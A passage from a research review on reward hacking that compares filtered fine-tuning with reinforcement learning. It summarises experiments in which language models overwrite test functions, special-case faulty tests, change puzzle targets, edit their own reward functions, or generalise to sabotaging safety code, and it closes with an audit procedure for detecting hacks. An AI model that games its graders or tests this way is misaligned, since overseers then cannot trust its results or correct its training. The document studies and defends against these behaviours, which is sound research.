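Before training, gpt-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,240 single attempts. When it could reflect and try again, it falsified the checklist in about 2 per cent of sequences on the version without the warning. Repeated attempts therefore gave the filter hacks that single attempts would almost never have produced.

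After training, the researchers tested each model with single attempts only. Two of the three models trained with repeated attempts edited their own reward functions in a few of the 1,024 trials. No model trained with single attempts did so.

However, a run stopped if it collected fewer than ten examples for a task, and two of the three single-attempt runs ended after the poetry task. Those models had much less training on serious hacks, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the sampling method matters when the number of hacks is equal. McKee-Reid and colleagues also used one model, default training settings and very small datasets. They report that Denison and colleagues got qualitatively similar results in a more realistic version of the curriculum, which also rewarded behavior other than hacking.

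### One per cent of hacks in another model's solutions

Hacks made up a large share of the accepted data in these two studies, but only about 1.2 per cent in the dataset that Khalifa and colleagues studied. That dataset consisted of o4-mini solutions that had passed their filter, and nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat.

In each puzzle, the model must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the tests, and can rewrite both. The training reward depends on whether the tests pass. A separate check, which the training never uses, determines whether the expression solves the original puzzle. A completion that passes the tests but fails this check is classed as a hack, so the researchers could count hacks exactly, without a judge.

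The filtered dataset had 15,599 solutions, of which roughly 190 were hacks. The researchers fine-tuned several open models on it for five epochs, then ran GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles. After the supervised stage alone, the models hacked almost none of the puzzles. Most of the models began to hack within about 100 steps of GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96 per cent when it always chose the most probable token, and 85 per cent at a temperature of 1. As hacking increased, the models solved fewer puzzles honestly.

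Two controls link this outcome to the hacks in the data. In the first, the researchers ran GRPO on eight models without the supervised stage, and six of them, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did not learn to hack. In the second, the run on cleaned data described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever hacked.

Reinforcement learning therefore turned a rare behaviour into the model's main strategy, probably because replacing the test with code that always passes works on every puzzle, whereas a correct expression works on only one. Updates from different puzzles would then all reinforce the hack, while the skill of finding correct expressions would improve more slowly.

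The form of the hack may also come from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost exclusively by overwriting the tests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through GRPO alone, instead changed the target number to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning examples taught a particular exploit. This is plausible, but the two models differ in size as well as training.

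The researchers then varied the share of hacks from 5 to 20 per cent in datasets of 2,000 solutions, using three smaller models. Models trained on more hacks began hacking earlier in GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent hacking with the lowest share and at around 50 per cent with the higher ones. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80 per cent in every case.

The Llama result suggests that the share of hacks in the training data matters more than their number, so an audit that reports only the number omits the more useful figure. When trained on the full dataset, which contained about 190 hacks, the model hacked less than 20 per cent of the time after GRPO. When trained on 2,000 solutions that included 100 hacks, it reached 80 per cent. The smaller dataset also gave the model less practice at solving puzzles without hacking, which may have made it more likely to hack.

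The habit also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. There the researchers showed the model up to three tests per problem and used GPT-5-nano to identify solutions that copied the expected values. These made up the following share of the solutions that passed the visible tests:

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
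| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

A third model, Qwen3-8B, was at 3 per cent after the supervised stage and 17 per cent after GRPO. None of the puzzle hacks involved copying test values, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a single trick. The judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so these rates are less exact than those for the puzzles.

Some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, did not learn to hack even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. The experiment also covers only open, single-step hacks, and its supervised data came from another model. The supervised stage by itself produced almost no hacking on the puzzles, so the evidence is about what supervised training prepares a model to do later.

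### Training sets that consist of hacks

Other researchers have fine-tuned models only on reward hacks to see how far the behaviour spreads. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks. In each dialogue, a user requests some work and states how it will be evaluated, for instance by a few unit tests or by whether the text uses short sentences. The assistant's reply does well on that measure but is poor work. GPT-4o generated the dialogues, and a filter removed any in which the assistant lied or gave dangerous advice, since earlier experiments had shown that training on such content can cause wider misbehaviour.

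After supervised fine-tuning on these dialogues, the models hacked in new situations. Some also showed emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour in areas unrelated to the training tasks. The filter makes it unlikely that openly harmful examples caused this misalignment.

It is less clear that the models learned to pursue reward in general. In a discussion of the results, Taylor and colleagues mention that on some questions the trained models were worse than the original model at avoiding a behaviour when told that a reward model would penalise it. A model that pursued reward would avoid the behaviour. These models may have learned, in part, to overdo whatever the user mentions.

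*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that, after fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm, models hacked successfully in 78 per cent of tasks where the hack did serious harm, up from 28 per cent. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 per cent. Both effects could be smaller outside the experiment, because the training and test tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure. Hacking generalised more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

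How far hacking spreads also depends on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on 371 solutions that used 13 types of exploit against coding graders, then tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent. After the same training, the two models were about equally able to hack, but GPT-OSS did so more readily.

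### Hacking learned from honest answers

Removing every hack from the data is not always enough, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They worked with GPT-4o-mini and coding problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. A correct function would therefore fail a test, and only a function that special-cased the faulty example would pass them all. They built the training set in three steps:

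1. They sampled ten completions per problem, using a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. Under this prompt, 28 per cent of completions were hacks.
2. For each problem they kept one completion that was not a hack, if there was one. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked the results by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

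The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell in a control that used the same honest completions but kept the system prompt during training, so the increase depended on removing the prompt between sampling and training.

The researchers attribute the effect largely to the model's reasoning. The filter examined only the final code, but supervised training raises the probability of every token in an accepted completion, including the reasoning before the code. Half of the accepted completions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model pointed this out in its reasoning, discussed a workaround, and then wrote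 the correct function. The filter accepts such a completion, so training on it makes similar reasoning more likely.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how honest examples can increase hacking. Suppose the original model reasons about the tests in 10 per cent of its answers when it has no special prompt. Of these answers, 40 per cent end in a hack, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The encouraging prompt raises the share of test-focused reasoning to 60 per cent. Once the filter has removed all the hacks, such reasoning still appears in 48 per cent of the remaining examples. Now suppose training teaches the model to reason about tests that often, but also halves both hack rates:

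| Model | Reasons about tests | Hacks after such reasoning | Hacks otherwise | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| After training on honest examples | 48% | 20% | 1% | 10.1% |
| Another original, already focused on tests | 80% | 40% | 2% | 32.4% |

Training makes each kind of answer more honest, but the overall hacking rate rises because the model reasons about tests much more often. If the model in the last row learned the same habits, its rate would fall from 32 to 10 per cent. With enough training on the honest examples, both models should stop hacking altogether.

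Results on other OpenAI models fit this pattern. When the researchers trained them on GPT-4o-mini's completions without the system prompt, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. Each model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

Readers of the work proposed several other explanations, one being that the filter selects problems as well as answers. If the model usually hacks wherever a hack is easy, the honest examples come mostly from problems where reasoning about hacks doesn't produce one, and training on those examples reinforces that reasoning. The researchers replied that with ten samples per problem they could often find an honest answer even where hacking was common. Sampling this way makes the selection of problems less skewed but may not remove the skew entirely.

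The data could also carry a signal that no reader would notice. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text generated by a model with the same origin, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. This sometimes happens, but the effect also appeared in other models, which is evidence against subliminal learning as the whole explanation. It may still have contributed, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had generated the data.

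Another reader compared the method to a known technique for making a prompt's effect permanent. A developer samples answers using a carefully written prompt, then trains the model on those answers without the prompt, and the model behaves as if the prompt were still there. On this account, every completion carries some trace of the prompt that produced it, even if it ends honestly. This is compatible with the researchers' own explanation, since such traces would be easiest to find in the reasoning.

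The researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. This weakens the simplest objection, that some hacks got past the filter. The judge did miss two or three special-cased solutions, but the researchers removed them by hand.

Training on the code without the reasoning would distinguish between several of these explanations. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the cause. Readers suggested this test, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable but had not run it.

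In the experiment, training without the system prompt on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as training with the prompt on only hacks. As a reader pointed out, training on hacks with the prompt is not the natural benchmark for deliberate training in hacking, because the model can learn simply to follow the prompt. Removing the prompt and training on hacks produced the most hacking.

The researchers think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, and they tested it on only one kind of task. An ordinary filtered run uses the same prompt for sampling and training, as did the control in which hacking fell. The risk applies to teams that sample with extra instructions, such as a hint about the grader, and then delete those instructions from the dataset.

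### Training on documents that only describe hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on text that contained no solutions to tasks. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its reward and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length, so a difference between the resulting models would have to come from the documents' claims rather than their topic.

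The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited subtle hacks, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone. A classifier counted a hack if, for example, the review exaggerated the phone's features. The table gives hacking rates for the largest model in an internal series and for a Haiku model:

| Model | Before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which it does not |
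|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The direction of the effect varied between models. Documents about Claude reward hacking did not increase hacking in the second-largest model of the series, and the researchers do not know why.

After training on documents about a Claude that reward hacks, the largest model mentioned maximising reward in its reasoning in 7.3 per cent of cases, up from 0.5 per cent. Open cheating on programming tests stayed very rare. After brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model that had not trained on the documents.

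Further training removed the most serious effects. Hu and colleagues applied either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of the kind developers use to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Test overwriting fell to zero or to a rate that could be due to chance. Small increases in subtler hacking remained, and they tended to be larger after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning used text from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own samples, which already reflected what it had learned from the documents.

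Reward-seeking reasoning could also return after training had reduced it. In an additional experiment, supervised fine-tuning first made this reasoning very rare. The researchers then trained the models in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. All of the models hacked more, but those previously trained on text about a hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. Similarly, in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a test after the supervised stage would have found almost nothing wrong.

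The main weakness is that the documents about a hacking Claude came to about 150 million tokens, repeated three times, which is far more text on the subject than ordinary training data would contain. Whether a response is a hack is also often a matter of judgement, since an honest review, for example, can sound enthusiastic. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

### Reinforcement learning on hackable tasks

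Policy gradients can produce reward hacking even when the earlier supervised data contains no hacks. *Steering RL Training* used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, where the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. It learned to do so within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and ended up hacking 79 per cent of the time. Later in training, it tried to overwrite the function in nearly all its answers, even when it had also solved the problem.

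EleutherAI got the opposite result with the same model family when it ran many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the programs counted as hacks were honest but incorrect attempts that passed weak tests. A single loophole that works on every problem is probably much easier to discover and reinforce than 26 separate ones, which would explain most of the difference.

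Hacking learned through reinforcement learning can also spread to other behaviour. According to Khalifa and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained Claude models that learned to hack coding tasks and later, in unrelated settings, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. Taylor and colleagues got a milder form of the same outcome from supervised training on harmless hacks.

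These results do not show which method causes more hacking, because the models, tasks and sources of data all differ. Even EleutherAI's two sets of experiments, which used the same problem set, aren't directly comparable, because the supervised runs trained on ready-made exploits, while the models in the reinforcement learning runs had to find exploits themselves.

None of the measurements above comes from a fair comparison of filtered fine-tuning and a policy gradient. A fair test would start both from the same checkpoint, use the same prompts and grader, and compare the number of hacks once both reach the same average reward. If they were compared after the same number of steps instead, the method that learns more slowly would have fewer hacks, even if it would hack just as often at the same reward.

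## Judging the claim that supervised fine-tuning is safer than reinforcement learning

No experiment has made that comparison fairly, so the belief that supervised fine-tuning is safer rests mostly on argument. The best-known arguments come from online discussions among alignment researchers. Most concern training on human-written outputs, so they may not all apply to filtered fine-tuning.

### A simple loss and a fixed label

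Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, made the argument about AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose such a system predicts tomorrow's share price. In a training episode, the software hides the prediction until the market has set the real price, which serves as the label. It then computes the loss as the distance between the two. Dai argued that reward hacking can't happen if only this simple and secure calculation ever has access to the prediction. He also stated the condition, usually taken for granted, that the system must not influence the label. If traders read the prediction first, they could move the price and make the prediction come true.

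Filtered fine-tuning breaks this condition because the labels in its loss are completions the model wrote. Even if the cross-entropy calculation is secure, the hack has already passed the grader and entered the dataset before the calculation runs.

Dai's argument also met an objection in its original setting from Alex Turner, who replied that a physical computer calculates the loss, so a capable system might find a way to tamper with it. Paul Christiano answered that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for such tampering. He saw the worry as one of inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. Dai added that a model that aims to match the label and one that aims to make the computer report a low loss behave identically in training, as long as neither tampers with anything.

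Dai later changed his mind and made a narrower claim. A supervised loss is usually simpler than a reward calculation, so it is harder to hack, though he would not depend on that for safety. Supervised training also doesn't explore, so it can't find a hack by chance. Any hacking would have to come from a model that had learned to seek a low loss.

The narrower claim doesn't cover filtered fine-tuning either, because although the training step involves no exploration, sampling 16 completions per prompt and keeping the ones that pass the filter does.

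### An imitator and its demonstrator

Christiano has given a simpler reason to prefer imitation. An imitator won't deliberately do things its demonstrator wouldn't do, while a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward. The argument is strong when the demonstrators are careful. If no programmer in the dataset special-cases the tests, the loss never directly rewards special-casing. Christiano was less convinced by another claim in the same discussions, that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to behave well just to get through training. He had not seen a precise argument for it.

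In filtered fine-tuning, the demonstrations are the model's own outputs that passed the filter. Filtering can make some behaviors far more common than they were in the starting model, but it can't add any that the starting model never produces.

Best-of-n selection multiplies a completion's probability by at most n. If the model learns the selected distribution exactly, one round of best-of-16 can raise a hack's probability from one in 10,000 to at most 16 in 10,000. Three rounds can multiply it by at most 4,096, and a hack that always scores highest reaches 34 per cent.

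A pass-or-fail filter that drops prompts without a pass does not limit how much more common a hack can become in one round. If only the hack passes, one full round can take it from very rare to 100 per cent of responses.

### Whether a model reproduces its training data

A later post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, argues that supervised training is more predictable than reinforcement learning. On this view, reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to exploit any flaw it can find in the rater. Supervised training creates no such incentive, and the model roughly reproduces its data. If 99 per cent of the dataset is good behaviour and 1 per cent is bad, the model should behave in about those proportions. Labelling or filtering the data is also easier, because the tools only have to work on that data and not on whatever a learner might invent.

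One reader replied that the proportions hold only if nobody has planted bad examples in the data and nobody steers the model with a prompt. A small amount of planted data can have a disproportionate effect, and a prompt that tells the model to act as an agent moves it far from most of its training text. The same reader thought the case against reinforcement learning was overstated. By default, the model doesn't see the reward or plan to get it, and training only reinforces behaviour that the model has already sampled, although long training could teach a capable model to plan for reward. Another reader expected fine-tuning on examples chosen because human raters like them to teach the same flattery as training on their ratings.

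The experiments in the previous section contradict the proportional prediction in both directions. Models trained on data with 1.2 per cent hacks hacked almost none of the puzzles until reinforcement learning brought out the behaviour, and GPT-4o-mini hacked more after training on data with no hacks.

The LessWrong discussion also includes a proposal that resembles filtered fine-tuning. A developer would replace the rater with a classifier that marks whether behaviour is good enough, and run it over a fixed collection of examples. The developer would then train the model on the marked collection and prompt it for behaviour marked as good. The proposal depends on the collection being fixed. If the current model writes the examples, the classifier has to judge whatever that model produces, and each new round may turn up more outputs that the classifier marks wrongly.

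### Less reinforcement learning at the same capability

Leong (2024) asked this question directly in *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* Fixing the capability level matters because a weak model is usually less dangerous than a strong one, regardless of training method.

One respondent argued that the real issue is how tightly training constrains the result. If a simulated robot is learning to walk and is rewarded only for reaching a distant point, it might learn to exploit an error in the simulated physics that flings it across the landscape. Training on recordings of people walking leaves little room for that. But an engineer could write a reward whose gradient matches the supervised one, and reinforcement learning would then constrain the result just as tightly. The respondent also noted that reinforcement learning on a fixed set of data leaves less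 room to explore, which makes many of its apparent risks less likely to arise.

Another reply was that with much less reinforcement learning, a developer might need a more capable underlying model to get the same useful work, and that the added capability brings its own risks. On this view, the kind of reinforcement learning matters more than the amount, and the worst kinds reward outcomes that the model can get by exploiting the grader or by using strategies that people don't understand.

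Another case from the thread is a model trained to imitate the outputs of a policy that was trained with reinforcement learning. It is hard to see why the imitator would be safer than the policy it copies. Many distilled models fit this description, because the stronger models that supply their data were usually trained with reinforcement learning.

Expert iteration against a set of tests selects on outcomes, so the warning about outcome rewards applies to it in full.

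### Properties to check instead of the label

The arguments above turn on facts about a run that its name doesn't settle. The table compares four common pipelines on seven of them.

| Property | Human demonstrations | Distillation from another model | Expert iteration | Online policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the outputs | People | The other model | The model in training | The model in training |
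| How a hack gets in | A person writes one and reviewers miss it | The other model writes one and the filter misses it | The model samples one and the grader accepts it | The model samples one and the grader accepts it |
| Rounds of selection on the model's own outputs | None | None | Usually a few | Often hundreds or thousands of small ones |
| Strength of selection | Depends on the reviewers | Often one pass-or-fail filter | Up to a factor of n per round with best-of-n, or one over the pass rate | Small per update, but it accumulates |
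| Negative weights | No | No | No | Usually |
| Distance moved from the starting model | Can be large | Can be large | Grows with each round | Grows with training unless something limits it |
| Can people read the data first? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a pause in each round | Only automatic checks are practical |

The first two rows matter most for reward hacking, and in those rows expert iteration matches the policy gradient rather than the other two supervised pipelines. In both methods, the grader has to withstand a search by the model being trained, so repairing the grader helps both. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Removing such an environment would protect a filtered fine-tuning run just as well.

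A distilled student doesn't search for hacks during training, but it can learn them from data written by a model that hacks. For example, o4-mini's filtered solutions still contained hacks.

Negative weights make training on old samples unstable, as shown earlier, but they also let a policy gradient directly lower the probability of completions that a later check identifies as hacks. A filter can only leave those completions out, which lowers their probability indirectly as other completions become more likely.

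Supervised pipelines have no general advantage in the row on distance, because training on data from another writer can move a model further from its starting point than training on its own filtered outputs does.

Safety rules sometimes use the label "reinforcement learning" too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. An Anthropic announcement the same month described a pause of several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, according to the news site OODA Loop. A pause defined this way does not make clear whether a team may run expert iteration in the same environments with the same grader.

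### The best case for a real difference

We still have two good reasons to expect less hacking from many filtered runs. People can search the finite dataset for hacks and remove any they find before training. A filtered run also usually goes through only a few rounds of selection, while an online run may make a thousand updates, each on completions that the previous updates have shaped.

Both advantages depend on how the team works. If a script samples, filters and trains for ten rounds overnight, nobody reads the samples, and the selection accumulates quickly. The table shows best-of-16 with full training in each round and a fixed grader. The KL divergence comes from the formula given earlier.

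| Rounds | Samples drawn per prompt | Equivalent single best-of-n | KL divergence from the start, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 256 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 48 | 4,096 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 64 | 65,536 | 10.1 |

Four rounds take four times as much sampling as one, but they select as strongly as choosing the best of 65,536 completions from the original model.

Reading the data would not have prevented the result with GPT-4o-mini, but it gives a team a chance to catch the most common problem, ordinary hacks that passed the grader.

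### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against a true reward

Testing whether milder-looking methods do less harm requires a true reward to compare with the grader's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built such a test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models, which are now very old. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways, by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded how the gold reward changed.

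In both cases, the gold reward rose at first and later fell while the smaller model's score kept improving. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for PPO. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The four rounds in the table above cover the same range.

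PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher KL divergence. A filtered run may therefore have optimised much harder against its grader than a PPO run with the same KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, which weakens any claim that filtering is safer because it keeps the model closer to its start.

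The methods looked much more alike when compared at the same score from the smaller reward model. PPO initially had a larger gap between that score and the gold reward, which favours best-of-n for mild optimisation. But PPO then peaked at a higher gold reward, so there is no clear winner. This comparison is the closest thing available to a test at equal reward.

The test provides only limited evidence about filtered fine-tuning, for two reasons. Its best-of-n method chooses among samples when a user asks a question but doesn't train on the chosen ones, so the test leaves out whatever a model would learn by generalising from them. PPO also ran mostly on default settings, and other settings might give different trends.

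The study also helps explain why limiting a run to a few rounds can protect it. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting on the score then gives half the expected improvement, because it favours lucky noise as much as quality, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better in the training data, and the reward model would keep scoring them higher even after extra length had stopped helping. A run that stops after a round or two produces fewer such answers.

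More rounds can help if the team updates the grader between them, but expert iteration with one fixed grader doesn't get this benefit. If people label fresh outputs and the team retrains the reward model k times during a PPO run, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of β d log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances from each round add together, and neither assumption had been tested.

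### Later evidence from supervised-style training

*SuperHF*, a 2023 student project by Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford, tested the belief on filtered fine-tuning. It proposed the method as a way to combine the safety of supervised fine-tuning with an automatic reward model. At each step, a model with 1 billion parameters wrote a batch of answers to one prompt and was fine-tuned on the answer that scored highest. The average reward rose steadily over 2,000 steps, but the model learned to fill its answers with cheerful farewells.

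One test prompt was a question about what to put in a friend's fridge to make it stink. The final model gave a sentence about not using harmful substances at home, followed by thanks, good wishes and reminders to stay safe. The reward model scored this answer 0.525, compared with 0.361 for a sensible refusal that one of the students wrote. Scores on separate tests fell from 0.627 to 0.559 for helpfulness, from 0.770 to 0.705 for honesty and from 0.638 to 0.534 for harmlessness.

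We can't tell from this project whether PPO would have hacked the reward model more. Chatain and colleagues tried nine PPO runs, and the reward never improved in any of them, so the policy had little chance to learn the reward model's flaws.

Training on a fixed dataset doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fit the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. These methods also lower the probability of rejected answers, so the result doesn't apply directly to training on accepted answers alone.

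Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model can safely move when its reward model has learned from a limited number of human comparisons. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and an average KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, the gain in true reward can't exceed

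σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof doesn't assume a particular training method, so the same ceiling applies to any policy that uses the same comparisons and stays within the same divergence, whether it was trained by filtering or by a policy gradient.

Aouad and colleagues also tested the law's predicted growth with the square root of log M. They had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The prediction fitted the results closely, with R² between 97 and 99 per cent. It held for best-of-n and for policy tilting, which shifts probability towards responses with higher scores.

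According to Aouad and colleagues, the KL budget should grow like log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Another full round of best-of-10 uses the same amount. A team that adds such rounds without improving its reward model is therefore relying on comparisons it doesn't have, whether or not it calls each round supervised fine-tuning.

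## Checking a filtered fine-tuning run for reward hacking

A team can measure whether its own run selects hacks and teaches them to the model. It needs some way to recognise hacks without relying on the grader that built the dataset. The check has six steps:

1. Before filtering, label a random set of completions as hacks or not. Calculate the hack rate among all of them and among those the grader accepted, separately for easy and hard prompts.
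2. Read a random set of accepted completions in full, including any reasoning before the answer.
3. Record the exact prompt used for sampling and whether training keeps it.
4. Train the model, and train a control on the same number of randomly chosen completions.
5. Measure hacking in both models and in the untrained one, on held-out prompts, with a second grader that the filter never used.
6. Repeat the run with new samples and new random seeds.

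### Labelling the samples

Suppose 200 of 1,000 completions pass the tests. Of the 1,000, 30 are attempted hacks, and 20 of those pass. The hack rate is then 3 per cent among all completions and 10 per cent among accepted ones. This increase is the selection effect. It is usually largest on hard prompts, so an overall average can hide it. The pass rate is a poor measure of difficulty here, because a prompt that the model passes only by hacking can look easy. Sorting prompts by the share of completions that the second grader marks correct is safer.

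Hidden tests can flag possible hacks, but failing one doesn't prove that a program is a hack. Khalifa and colleagues describe a program that adds up time intervals and mishandles overlaps. It passed the visible tests because none of them contained an overlap. Another program compared its input with two visible test lists and returned the stored answers. Neither program works in general, but only the second is a hack. Hidden tests also miss hacking attempts in programs that are otherwise correct, so attempts should be counted separately. In the LeetCode experiment described earlier, where Qwen3-4B could overwrite the test function, the trained model gave a correct solution and also tried to overwrite the function in 14 per cent of its answers.

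If a language model does the labelling, people should check a sample of its labels. Khalifa and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 96 per cent of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's LeetCode answers. But Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.60, because two labellers who almost always answer "no hack" will usually agree by chance.

Rare hacks also mean many false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers. At a true hack rate of 1 per cent, it flags 5.85 per cent of completions, and only about one flag in seven is right. If d is the share of hacks it catches and f the share of honest answers it flags, the corrected estimate is

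hack rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

which here gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1 per cent.

### How many accepted completions to read

At a hack rate r, the chance that n randomly chosen completions contain no hack is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number to read for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one:

| Hack rate | Completions to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
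| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To be fairly confident of finding at least one hack, a reader needs to read about 3/r completions, where r is the hack rate. A reader who finds no hack in 300 completions can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent, which still allows up to 500 hacks in a dataset of 50,000. A reader who misses one hack in three needs to read about 450 completions for the same confidence.

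These numbers apply to each difficulty group separately. They are enough to detect hacks but not to measure their rate precisely, since three hacks in 300 completions are consistent with any rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. Once a reader finds one hack, it is more efficient to search the whole dataset for similar ones, such as programs that contain the test inputs or modify a test file.

Step 3 takes almost no time and can reveal the kind of prompt change that led GPT-4o-mini to learn hacking from honest answers. If the two prompts differ, the control should use the same pair.

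### Testing the trained model

The held-out prompts must give the model a chance to hack. A December 2025 benchmark of remedies, which introduced the LeetCode set-up, measured hacking on problems with the loophole and correctness on problems without it. It also varied the name of the test function, in case the model had only memorised one name.

Khalifa and colleagues calculate the hack rate among answers that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every test would appear never to hack. But this rate can rise simply because the model gives fewer correct answers, so it is better to report it alongside the hack rate among all answers and the rate of truly correct answers.

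The tests should cover several system prompts, as well as no system prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LeetCode experiment and found that the model hacked 54 per cent of the time even when the system prompt told it not to.

For the control, the team draws completions at random from the unfiltered pool, with the same number for each prompt as in the filtered dataset. On average, the first update on a model's own unfiltered samples changes nothing, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline adds no bias. A clear rise in the control's hack rate therefore suggests a problem other than the filter. The rates in this table are invented:

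| Untrained | Random samples | Filtered samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | The filter selected hacks, or reasoning that leads to them |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | The prompt changed between sampling and training, or the model overfitted a small dataset |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The model already hacked, and the filter neither helped nor hurt |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | The filter removed hacks |
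| 2% | 2% | 2% | No sign of a problem on these prompts |

In the first case, the team can remove every hack it finds and train again. If the rate falls back to 2 per cent, the hacks were the cause. If the rate stays high, the team can next examine the reasoning in the accepted completions and the choice of prompts.

The last row is reassuring only if training ends with filtered fine-tuning, because Khalifa and colleagues' models began to hack only during later reinforcement learning. A team that plans a reinforcement learning stage can run a short trial from both the filtered model and the control, and compare how soon each starts to hack.

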